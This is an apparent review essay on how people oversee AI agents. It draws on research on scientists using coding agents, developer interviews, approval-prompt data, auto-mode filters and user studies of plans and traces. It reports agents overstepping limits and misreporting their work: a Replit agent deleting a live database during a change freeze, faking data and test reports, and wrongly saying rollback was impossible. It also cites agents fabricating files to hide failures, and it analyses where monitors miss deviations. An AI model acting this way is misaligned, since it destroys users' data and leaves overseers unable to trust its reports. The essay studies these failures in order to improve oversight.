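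An analysis can look fine on all of these plots and still be off by one frame. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers it 1. If a MATLAB file records that a walk starts at frame 10, a Python script that uses the number unchanged will start one frame late, at the eleventh. The code runs without errors, but each label may be on the wrong frame. Passi and Singh report this as a recurring problem that Ryo described, but they don't trace it to a particular run.

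| What the overseer checks | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final averages | Values far from the expected answer | One fly standing in for the group |
| Left and right leg traces | Mixed-up or badly tracked legs | Missing smoothing; a one-frame shift |
| Velocity against the cutoff | Missing smoothing; a badly placed cutoff | A one-frame shift |
| Shaded walking periods | Labels on a fly that is grooming or still | A one-frame shift |

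None of the displayed cues reliably reveals the one-frame shift. A researcher could catch it with a test whose answer she already knows, such as an artificial recording in which a leg lifts at frame 100 and the label should change at that frame. But she would only build such a test if she already suspected the problem. How much the shift matters depends on the research question. It hardly changes the average length of a stance, because the start and end move together, but a study of how quickly the legs react to the light would get every timing wrong by one frame.

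These agents could not be relied on to inspect the plots themselves. Horstmann and colleagues found that on every task where agents looked at images of their own intermediate results, they misread the image, dismissed the problem or looked at the wrong thing more often than they made an improvement. In one run, Codex noticed that an image of a fly was badly aligned and attributed this to the fly's wings, but the error was in its own rotation code. Codex's fix changed nothing, yet it judged the alignment acceptable and carried on. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and newer models may be better at this.

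Passi and Singh use the leg plots to illustrate real-time monitoring, but Ryo had no live display and was explaining the plots to them in conversation. The episode suggests what a good live display might contain, but it is weak evidence that someone could spot the problem and intervene while an agent is running.

### Why a full record is not enough

The team discovered the stand-in fly because the agent's run left records and someone who understood the task read them. This is harder than it sounds. Passi and Singh's example is Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents that plan, write code, execute it, read files and browse the web. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, analysed its attempt at a trivia question: of the US cities where presidents were born, which two are farthest apart from west to east? The agents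 exchanged 90 messages, and the log contained 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at an ordinary pace. The answer was also wrong. (The right one is Braintree and Honolulu.)

Epperson and colleagues then watched people with experience of language models work with this log and a similar one. Six of them had 15 minutes per log to identify what had gone wrong, and they read for about ten minutes on average before trying a change. Eight others received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer on one question. Only two succeeded. These participants could see the correct answer, whereas an ordinary director may have no reason to suspect an error.

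Logs are hard to check partly because they are long, but also because a mistake can come with a sensible explanation. In one of Horstmann and colleagues' trials, an agent stopped its own training process, giving as its reason that the process had been running for 458 minutes. The process had started 11 minutes earlier, and the agent had mistaken total processor time for elapsed time. A reader could catch this only by comparing the explanation with the launch several steps before it. The model's written reasoning can't be relied on to settle such questions. Passi and Singh add that the relevant information is scattered across plans, tool calls and memory, and that users often can't work out from it why an agent relaxed a constraint or changed its strategy.

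Passi and Singh recommend that builders design for "actionable, not exhaustive, transparency", which means highlighting the critical cues that let a person recognise a failure while there is still time to intervene. Many current displays are built around whatever is easy to log, such as a scrolling list of tool calls, which won't help a user notice that the agent has kept a made-up fact from a tool's output. Ryo's leg traces are much better, because an expert can check two lines in a few seconds. Passi and Singh use the term "method-critical cues" for such signals, which let a scientist see whether the analysis still reflects the behaviour it is supposed to describe.

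### Who knows which cues matter?

However, someone has to know the cues in advance. To put the leg traces on a screen, a designer must know that walking flies alternate their legs and that a broken pattern points to an earlier mistake. The builder of a general-purpose coding agent can't be expected to know the equivalent cues in every field. Ryo knows them for flies, presumably because he has worked closely with such data. If Mitchell and colleagues are right that overseers lose skill, scientists who delegate most of their analyses may gradually forget what they need to know to choose the cues.

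A selective display also hides whatever its designer thought unimportant. Uber's tablet in Tempe, for example, left out the changing classifications. Passi and Singh accept that nobody can anticipate every failure, which seems a good reason to keep the full record available in addition to the selected cues.

But some useful cues don't require specialist knowledge. A coding agent could report how many distinct flies, patients or customers contributed to an average, and warn when it finds duplicated data. These checks would probably have exposed the stand-in fly, and a builder could offer them to everyone who analyses data. The one-frame shift is harder to catch, but software could at least flag each point where data pass between Python and MATLAB. In practice, I expect builders would supply the general checks and directors would add the few that depend on their field.

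### How much to put in the prompt

Scientists can also try to prevent errors by specifying the method before the run. The laboratory debated how much to specify. A minimal prompt gives the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt adds intermediate steps, file conventions, helper functions and background.

Rachel, who supervised the project, asked her colleagues, "What would we call cheating?" She worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that the agent would only assemble a plan the scientists had written. A minimal prompt exposes the agent's own assumptions, including the bad ones, but it also leaves the agent more room to misread the goal.

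This is mainly a problem for people who test agents. A scientist who just wants the right answer doesn't mind giving the agent the solution, but doing so takes time. She is also likely to leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention, and "average each fly first" is probably obvious to anyone who studies flies.

Longer prompts can also cost more to run. In one small experiment, the agent used more tokens, the units of text by which builders commonly charge, with the maximal prompt than with the minimal one. It also did slightly worse with the minimal prompt. Ryo had expected the minimal prompt to make the agent explore more and therefore produce more text.

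A fuller prompt doesn't guarantee success either. Horstmann and colleagues gave Claude Code and Codex a whole seven-stage analysis, with a minimal prompt in some runs and a maximal prompt in others. No run passed the final statistical comparison. In the maximal runs, nearly half of the model files that the agents submitted for two of the stages didn't follow the format set out in the prompt. The agents made no such errors when they worked on one stage at a time and had fewer instructions to keep track of.

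Some kinds of detail did help. When Horstmann and colleagues told agents how they would measure success on a task of locating points on a fly's body, the agents began checking their own results against the target. Removing descriptions of files the agents didn't need kept them from wasting effort on those files. It seems better to describe the standard for a good result than to dictate every step. But a numerical target alone would not have ruled out the stand-in fly, so the director also has to specify any parts of the method that are required. Horstmann and colleagues also included notes in their prompts on indexing conventions that differed between data types, which prevents the one-frame shift.

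### The recommendations and who would pay for them

Passi and Singh conclude that builders and deployers should share responsibility for oversight. They ask builders to let users trace an output to the steps that produced it, for example by clicking on part of a result. They also ask builders to provide usable controls for steering an agent before a run, with guidance on what each setting does, and to adapt what they display to the field, the task and the user. A novice may need alerts and summaries, while an expert on a high-stakes task needs detailed traces.

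In their view, deployers should adopt an agent only if they have access to logs and a right to independent assessment. Deployers should decide in advance what counts as an incident, and include unsound methods as well as security breaches. They should also specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials or demand a rerun, and ensure those people have the time, training and expertise to do so. Teams and organisations need their own review procedures, so that oversight doesn't rest with the individual user.

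The laboratory episodes most strongly support the advice about time and expertise, since that is how the team caught the stand-in fly. Clickable results would have let a reader trace the average to the single fly behind it, but only if she had thought to question a number that looked right. The experimental evidence for interactive tools is also thin. Five of the six people who compared two versions of Epperson and colleagues' debugging tool preferred the one that let them edit and replay the agents' messages, but they described the errors equally well with the simpler version. Audit rights may be valuable elsewhere, but they would have changed nothing here because the laboratory already had the logs.

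Passi and Singh don't estimate what their recommendations would cost. Builders would have to pay for the design work, and Passi and Singh acknowledge that the market often rewards seamless completion over work that people can inspect. Much therefore depends on what customers demand. A large university may be able to negotiate for logs and independent audits, but a single laboratory with a standard subscription probably can't.

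Careful checking would mostly take staff time, which uses up part of what deployers hoped to save with the agent. Some will accept this after an expensive failure. Passi and Singh cite a Business Insider report that Amazon responded to major outages in its shopping business by requiring documentation, dual review and approval for high-risk software changes. Amazon itself lost orders when its systems failed, but much of the harm from a laboratory's flawed analysis falls on other researchers, so the laboratory has less reason to check carefully.

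The recommendations contain no list for directors. Passi and Singh call users necessary to oversight but argue that they shouldn't be responsible for supervising systems that weren't designed for it. That is fair to an office manager who can't read a script, but I think a scientist should bear more responsibility. When she publishes a result, she vouches for the method, even if an agent chose it. One sentence in the prompt or a look at the spread between flies would have caught the stand-in fly, so the duty was achievable, as Porter and colleagues require. The one-frame shift is harder to find, but anyone who regularly moves data between MATLAB and Python can foresee it.

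Shifting duties from the director to the deployer also does little in a small laboratory, where the same scientist may choose the agent, set its permissions, write the prompt and decide how much time to spend checking its work.

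## Software developers supervising coding agents

Software developers probably have more practice supervising agents than people in any other profession. Software engineering makes up nearly half of the agent activity in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which samples about a million tool calls from the company's customers. Unlike an office manager, developers can run an agent's code to see whether it works, and they can undo most changes to it with version control, which stores earlier states of the code.

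### How 17 developers do it

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. The researchers worked at Microsoft. So did 12 of the developers, because developers at other firms hesitated to discuss confidential work. Sixteen of the 17 used agents several times a week, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. Less experienced people probably oversee agents less well than this group does. Passi also co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy* and the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so the three works are not independent.

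The researchers asked what developers do before, during and after a run, and sorted the answers into four kinds of work. The earliest is a priori control, restricting the agent before giving it any task. One developer keeps a list of things the agent must never delete. Another constantly improves a file of standing instructions that explains the code to the agent. Others accept the default settings, and several felt they had little control over what the agent did. One had to ask another team to install the agent and believed that team had chosen the model. In a firm like that, the person who notices the agent's mistakes may not be able to change its settings.

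Developers then plan the task with the agent, which Dhanorkar and colleagues call co-planning. They question its draft plan, divide the work into pieces they can test separately, and sometimes write the crucial lines themselves. One developer learned to do this after an agent made an important technical decision in one part of a project and contradicted it hours later. Knowing how much to spell out is hard. Another developer imagined asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent may write code for only that route, when the program needs a setting for how long to stop.

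Hardly any of the developers monitored the agent while it worked. Most never chose to look at its reasoning, and those who did only skimmed it. They noticed trouble indirectly, for example when a run took unusually long. One developer found that an agent rarely got back on track after a correction, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that live monitoring seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small. That may change, since agents now run for longer. According to Anthropic, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted runs in Claude Code, its coding agent, went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

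Developers discussed post hoc review, done after the agent has finished, more than any other kind of oversight. How strictly they review depends on the stakes. One developer reads and approves every line, because colleagues make decisions that rely on someone knowing what the code does. Another lets the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing is slow because people understand code less well when they didn't write it. One developer spent quite a while working through the agent's code just to change something like a font size. If the agent fixes a mistake, the developer has to review everything again, because the fix may have changed other parts of the code.

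### Four shortcuts

Developers can't check all this code thoroughly, so they take shortcuts. Several assume the agent did what its plan said. One looks at the plan and the result and doesn't care what happens in between. Reviewing the plan can catch a bad plan but not a faulty script, which is apparently what deleted Davidov's family photos.

Other developers take passing tests as proof that the code is correct. One suggested that nobody would need to look at the code if the tests were guaranteed to be good. However, a test covers only the cases someone thought of, and sometimes the agent writes the tests too. The agent that used one fruit fly to represent the whole group also passed its test.

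A third shortcut is to glance over the function names, the agent's summary of its changes, or a diagram of the code. The summary and often the diagram come from the agent itself, so they may repeat its mistakes.

Finally, developers tend to trust the agent when they know too little to check its work. One released a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gives two agents the same prompt and feels more confident if they agree, which helps only if the agents don't make the same mistakes. This is arguably the riskiest shortcut, because developers use it when they are least able to recognise an error. They have the time and authority to reject the code but lack what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

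Dhanorkar and colleagues initially disagreed about whether these habits were risky shortcuts or coping mechanisms, and settled on describing them as imperfect but necessary. That description is fair to the developers, but interviews can't show how many errors developers miss because of each habit.

### The Replit database deletion

Most of these shortcuts rely on the agent's reports about its own work, which can be false. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a platform for creating software from descriptions in ordinary language. According to TechTarget, Lemkin complained on X on 17 July that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had misreported a test result. The next day he posted that it had deleted his live database. Fortune (2025) reported that this wiped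 out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. SFist (2025) reported that he had also told the agent to show him every proposed change before implementing it, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze seems to have existed only as text in a conversation, so it held only as long as the agent complied.

He could see the conversation and what the agent told him about its work, but he didn't know that the development and live versions of the app shared one database. An approval prompt that mentioned only "the database" might not have helped him much.

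When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run commands without permission and had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. According to Tom's Hardware, it also rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. It told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work, but this was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. He could have checked the claim, because The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already stated that a rollback covers database changes. He later told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's account if he had known what he knew by then. The agent generated both statements, so its remark about panic deserves no more trust than its claim about the rollback.

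Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data, called this "unacceptable" and offered a refund. The company improved its rollback system and promised a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. It also began separating development databases from live ones. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, all users were due to get this change automatically. Replit now describes separate databases as standard for published apps.

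Lemkin directed the agent, oversaw it and was the main person affected. He can be faulted for letting it keep working near live data a day after he accused it of inventing reports. But Replit had used a single database for both versions of the app, and separate databases would have protected his data even if he had paid no attention. Replit therefore seems to bear most of the responsibility, and its changes suggest that it reached a similar conclusion.

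### What users do with approval prompts

Lemkin wanted to approve each change, but nothing forced the agent to wait for him. Claude Code has a setting that makes it ask for permission before it runs a command or modifies a file, and this was the default until August 2026. However, people may not read the requests.

Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

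One interpretation is that users grow complacent. Approval prompts are tedious and the actions are usually harmless, so people turn the prompts off, and each run without a disaster makes this seem safer than it is. Anthropic prefers a more favourable interpretation, that experienced users move from approving every step to monitoring the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. It concludes that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

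The rise in interruptions is weak evidence of monitoring. Users who no longer get prompts can't reject a request and have to interrupt instead, so some of the increase may be objections they would previously have made by rejecting requests. Anthropic classified only 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The interviews also suggest that users weren't actively monitoring, although they cover few people and predate most of this data.

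The figures don't establish complacency either. Claude Code's defaults steered new users towards manual approval, so some of the change may just be users switching to the setting they prefer. Users who reached 750 sessions may also have trusted agents more from the start. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so these users averaged about five sessions a day. Some of the trust may be justified. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

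Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. An approval rate of 97% proves little by itself, since a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. But the gap between prompts and plans fits what developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues. Perhaps experienced users now focus on the plan, and few watch the agent carry it out.

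### The arithmetic of approval prompts

Even an attentive reviewer faces a problem if dangerous actions are rare. In an invented example, an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which one in 500 is a consequential deviation. A reviewer objects to 80% of the deviations and mistakenly to 5% of the harmless actions. Now suppose a filter shows the reviewer only the riskiest 5% of actions, which contain 80% of the deviations.

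| | Reviewer sees every action | Reviewer sees the riskiest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Actions shown | 10,000 | 500 |
| Deviations among them | 20 | 16 |
| Justified objections | 16 | 12.8 |
| False alarms | 499 | 24.2 |
| **Share of objections that are justified** | **3%** | **35%** |
| **Share of all deviations caught** | **80%** | **64%** |

The general formula is:

share of objections that are justified = (p × h) ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

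Here p is the share of the actions shown that are deviations, h is the share of those deviations that the reviewer catches, and f is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer objects to. The filter raises p from 0.2% to 3.2%. The reviewer catches 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of all deviations, which is h multiplied by the share of deviations that the filter shows.

Without the filter, about one in 32 of the reviewer's objections is justified, and the reviewer may reasonably conclude that objecting is a waste of time. The filter raises this to about one in three, but it also keeps four of the 20 deviations from reaching the reviewer. These may well be the ones that look ordinary, such as an unsound method of analysis.

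The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches 80% of the visible deviations whether there are 500 prompts or 10,000. If reviewing more prompts makes the reviewer less attentive, the filter can also increase the total number of deviations caught. With these numbers, it does so when the reviewer's catch rate without the filter is below 64%, provided the rate stays at 80% with the shorter list.

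An experiment by Anthropic suggests that 80% is far too optimistic. The company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were part of an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

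At a 5% catch rate, a reviewer who sees every action catches one of the 20 deviations in the example. A fresh reviewer with the filter, at 17%, catches between two and three, so most deviations still get through. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so people may be more careful at work. Part of the decline in catch rate could also reflect differences between people, if those who got through many prompts were the ones who clicked faster.

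The same experiment tested Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews risky actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed. The software returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans.

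An earlier account, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives figures to compare with those for the invented filter. The version it describes wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. If one action in 500 overstepped instructions, about 29% of that version's blocks would be justified. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where someone had noticed the problem, so the hardest ones to notice may be missing.

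On this evidence, an automatic check is better at stopping obviously dangerous commands than a person clicking through prompts. But Anthropic tested its own product and benefits if customers let agents run for longer. It also concedes that switching to the automatic check is arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every action.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that, beyond the tedium of prompts, "oversight degrades the overseer". This is Bainbridge's irony applied to agents. The decline can reinforce itself, because overseers who have become less skilled check less and approve more, which leaves them even less practice.

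They also describe a feedback loop through training. Builders often treat people's approval as a sign that a system has done well, but a tired overseer may approve a plan because it reads smoothly. Training on that approval can favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are easier to approve without thinking, even if nobody intends this. They warn that an agent might learn which failures its overseer is unlikely to notice, and cite research in which agents hid failures by fabricating files.

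Much of their evidence for lasting decline comes from studies that didn't involve AI agents: studies of doctors who performed colonoscopies with AI assistance, students who used chatbots, people who wrote essays with a language model, and people who operated several drones at once. For agents, they rely mainly on Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews, a workshop paper on how closely engineers engage with coding assistants, and personal accounts, including an anonymous Reddit post. These sources support the claim that people skim and get bored, but they don't measure the same overseers' skills before and after months of working with agents.

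Anthropic's experiment adds better evidence of fatigue, but people recover from a dull session far more easily than from a lost skill. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential". Long-term skill loss seems plausible to me, given how often it appears with other automation, but nobody has yet shown how large or fast it is for people who supervise agents.

Their remedies fall into six groups:

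- Strategic friction makes people think before they approve, for example by recording their own view before they see the agent's.
- Decision design saves attention for choices that need it. The agent works within fixed limits and presents related changes together, while software checks whatever requires no judgement.
- Behavioural monitoring looks for signs of inattention, such as reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same. Deployers can also plant known errors and see whether the overseer finds them.
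- Training includes regular practice at the task without AI.
- Workload rules provide breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long runs.
- Role design gives oversight to people with the right expertise who don't benefit from approving the work, and removes targets that reward sheer output.

Builders would have to supply most of the first two, and deployers most of the last three. Planted errors look especially useful because they test whether oversight works before an accident happens. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a large test of this kind. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that the data could end up in performance reviews. Friction also has a commercial cost, since early evidence suggests that people dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. Role design offers little help to someone like Lemkin,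 who directed the agent, oversaw it and wanted the app finished.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people using a search engine evaluate its results, whereas people using an agent have to authorise actions partway through a long plan. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The first reply is stronger than the second. Anthropic's usage figures show that people do adapt, but not whether they become better overseers.

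They argue that better explanations and logs are not enough, because these help only if the overseer still has the attention and skill to use them. Explanations can also be wrong or create false confidence, and no interface can make up for an overlong shift or an unqualified reviewer. This argument is persuasive, and they accept that better tools are part of the solution. Controlled tests of interfaces could measure how much the tools help.

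The last objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They respond that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on human preferences can't replace oversight if the people giving feedback are no longer attentive. They also doubt that a flexible agent could ever be perfect, because its users want conflicting things.

Automatic approval challenges their position more than any of these objections do, because it already works reasonably well. They recommend automated checks only for matters that don't require judgement, but auto mode also requires judgement about what the user has consented to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For instance, a request to clean up a set of code changes doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the history of those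 changes. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users would then make only the most consequential decisions, with less practice from routine ones.

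## User studies of plans and action traces

If people make only the most consequential decisions about an agent's work, how well they oversee it depends heavily on what they can see when they decide. Researchers have begun to test this by showing people an agent's plan, its action trace or a summary, and recording which mistakes they catch.

### Checking the plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an early and fairly large experiment with 248 participants from the recruitment site Prolific. Each participant worked through six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as paying a credit card bill, setting an alarm and booking a flight. An agent built on GPT-3.5 wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve, correct or replace each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. The researchers measured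 plan quality, correct outcomes, workload and "calibrated trust", which means trusting good plans and distrusting bad ones.

The agent started with a correct plan for three tasks and a flawed one for the other three. In all four groups, trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time, the same score as trusting every plan. Participants came close to doing that, and no group scored above 27% on the tasks that began with flawed plans.

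Editing the plan helped when the plan was flawed. In a currency exchange task, the agent had put two transactions into one step, but it could take only one action per step, so it always failed unless someone split the step. Editing raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and letting people edit it lowered the success rate from 95% to 75% when they couldn't also control the execution. Checking individual actions helped in a task about a trip to Japan, where the plan was correct but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who could check each action succeeded in 22% to 23% of cases, compared with 3% to 6% for those who couldn't. Across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement consistently improved the outcome, and both increased the workload.

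In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four strategies, which differed in how much users delegated and how closely they stayed involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan, but the gains in users' ability to correct such actions once they occurred were weaker. Planning therefore seems to work mainly as steering, in Passi and Singh's sense, preventing some errors but doing little to help people notice the rest. Chen and colleagues suggest that intervention also depended on whether people could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement.

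### A clearer trace

Microsoft's Magentic-UI (2025) is an interface for supervising an agent that uses a web browser. Users can edit the plan, take over the browser, and approve actions that can't be undone. The interface shows the agent's steps as text, with a summary of each group of steps, next to a live view of the browser and a series of screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could find the agent's mistakes with this display, then tried to improve the display. They ran three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology firm.

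In the first study, participants supervised the agent on three tasks at once: putting a pizza in a restaurant's online cart, listing the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and calculating what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Of the 31 attempts that ran to completion, 16 ended with a wrong result, including 10 of the 12 on the aquarium task. In the most common error, which affected six participants, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three of them noticed, but none of the three got the right answer. Participants also found the text long and repetitive, much like the Magentic-One logs.

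The second study compared three summaries of finished runs, which the researchers made by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a short text with links to screenshots. The third, called a specification, listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, such as that a museum member wouldn't bring guests. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The specification took longest, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. However, each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference.

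In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues attached the specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it led to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four finished runs with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the runs in each set had ended in a wrong answer. The counts in the first two rows below are calculated from the averages and accuracy rates in the paper.

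| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per judgement | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display saved a little time and raised confidence, but it didn't help participants catch any more errors. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the original display. The gain in speed is uncertain with so few participants, since the 95% confidence interval for the time saved on recognised errors includes zero.

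The green ticks are a plausible cause of the rise in misplaced confidence. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent's trace recorded it as complete, even if it wasn't, so a tick could make the agent's mistake more convincing. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also suspect the ticks.

### Alerts for people doing other work

Many people want to use agents in the background, where they can't follow a trace. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small window that stays on the screen while the agent works. A second AI model compares screenshots from before and after each action. As consecutive failed actions add up, the window turns from green to yellow, then orange, then red, and the agent pauses at red. When the user returns, a narrated replay shows what the agent has done.

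The 30 participants solved arithmetic problems while an agent copied students' scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers had told the agent to put two errors in each column of 16 scores. Participants tried an ordinary chat window, a chat window with a small display of written summaries that never changed colour, and Sidekick. On average they left 1.3 errors uncorrected with Sidekick, 2.5 with chat alone and 2.3 with the written summaries. One participant complained that the summaries' unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine". Arithmetic scores, workload and time spent checking the agent didn't differ significantly between the three interfaces.

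This is a larger improvement in error correction than the new Magentic-UI display achieved, but it's hard to know which feature caused it. Participants praised the colours, but the window turned yellow only after more than three failed actions in a row, and one wrong score might not cause that many, so the replay may have mattered more. Sidekick's lead over the chat window in total score across both tasks was also not statistically significant.

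### Defects that pass the checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied what people do when everything on the screen suggests success. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python knowledge six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and passed them despite a hidden defect in the other two. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent.

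Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. Of the 43 failures, 34 came with a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with agents made no detectable difference.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than rely on the supplied checks, but often what they did couldn't have revealed the defect. In one task, the code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code would not necessarily expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence that revealed the defect in 35 cases. In five of these they didn't understand the evidence, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

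After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. In the second round they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. Practice may explain some of the improvement. A visible failure also seemed to make participants more attentive, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

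### One purchase on four displays

How well a user can oversee an agent depends heavily on what the display shows, as a hypothetical purchase illustrates. An office manager asks an agent to buy one toner cartridge for at most €80. She approves a plan to find a compatible cartridge, choose a one-off purchase and pay with the office card. But the one-off price is €84, so the agent chooses a monthly subscription at €76. The page freezes when the agent places the order, so it clicks again, and the shop accepts both orders.

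| Display | What the manager sees | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | "I ordered the cartridge for €76. It arrives on Thursday." | The subscription and the second order |
| Full trace | 50 steps, including the choice of a subscription, a page that didn't respond and a second click | Both, if she skims; even a careful reader can't be sure that the first click worked |
| Plan beside actual steps | "One-off purchase" next to "monthly delivery" | The second order, which looks like another attempt at a planned step |
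| Irreversible actions checked against the shop and card accounts | One expected payment of €76 next to two orders, two subscriptions and €152 in charges | Whether the cartridge fits the printer |

The final answer satisfies everything she asked for, which supports Mitchell and colleagues' claim that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch agents' errors. Comparing the agent's actions with the plan works well for catching the subscription, where the agent visibly did something else, but poorly for the duplicate order, where the steps in the plan stayed the same. Checking the account reveals both problems but not how the agent chose the cartridge. The manager still needs the trace for that, just as the fruit fly researchers needed the logs to find out that the agent had used only one fly.

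### Evidence from outside the agent

The agent registered the first click as a failure, so it clicked again and reported a single order. It would have written the same report if the first click really had failed, which means the manager can't tell from the report whether the agent placed one order or two. The shop's records show both orders because they depend on what the shop received, not on what the agent registered.

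Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something in light of new evidence, makes the difference concrete. Suppose 5% of such purchases end in a duplicate order. The agent reports a single order in 90% of those cases and in 99% of normal ones. After reading a report of one order, the manager should put the chance of a duplicate at:

(0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.99) = 4.6%

She has learned almost nothing. Suppose instead that a card statement shows a single charge in 99% of normal cases and only 2% of duplicate cases, perhaps because the other charge is late. If she sees one charge, the chance of a duplicate falls to about 0.1%.

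Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, build this distinction into their definition of a verifiable agent. Evidence outside the model's own narrative must be able to show whether the agent succeeded, followed the rules and caused important side effects. They recommend comparing the observed state of the world with the goal instead of asking the model whether it thinks it succeeded. One Magentic-UI participant needed this comparison. The participant believed the log, which recorded three items in the restaurant cart, but the browser showed only two.

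Evidence of what an agent did can be more or less independent of the agent. A receipt that the shop sends to the manager is separate from the agent's report, but one that the agent quotes in its summary is part of it. A changed file is good evidence of the change, unless the agent can also alter the file's history. Screenshots come from the browser, but the agent's actions determine which pages they show. Sidekick's second model is partly independent, but it may judge an action by the agent's current subgoal, so it can count the action as a success even when the subgoal is mistaken.

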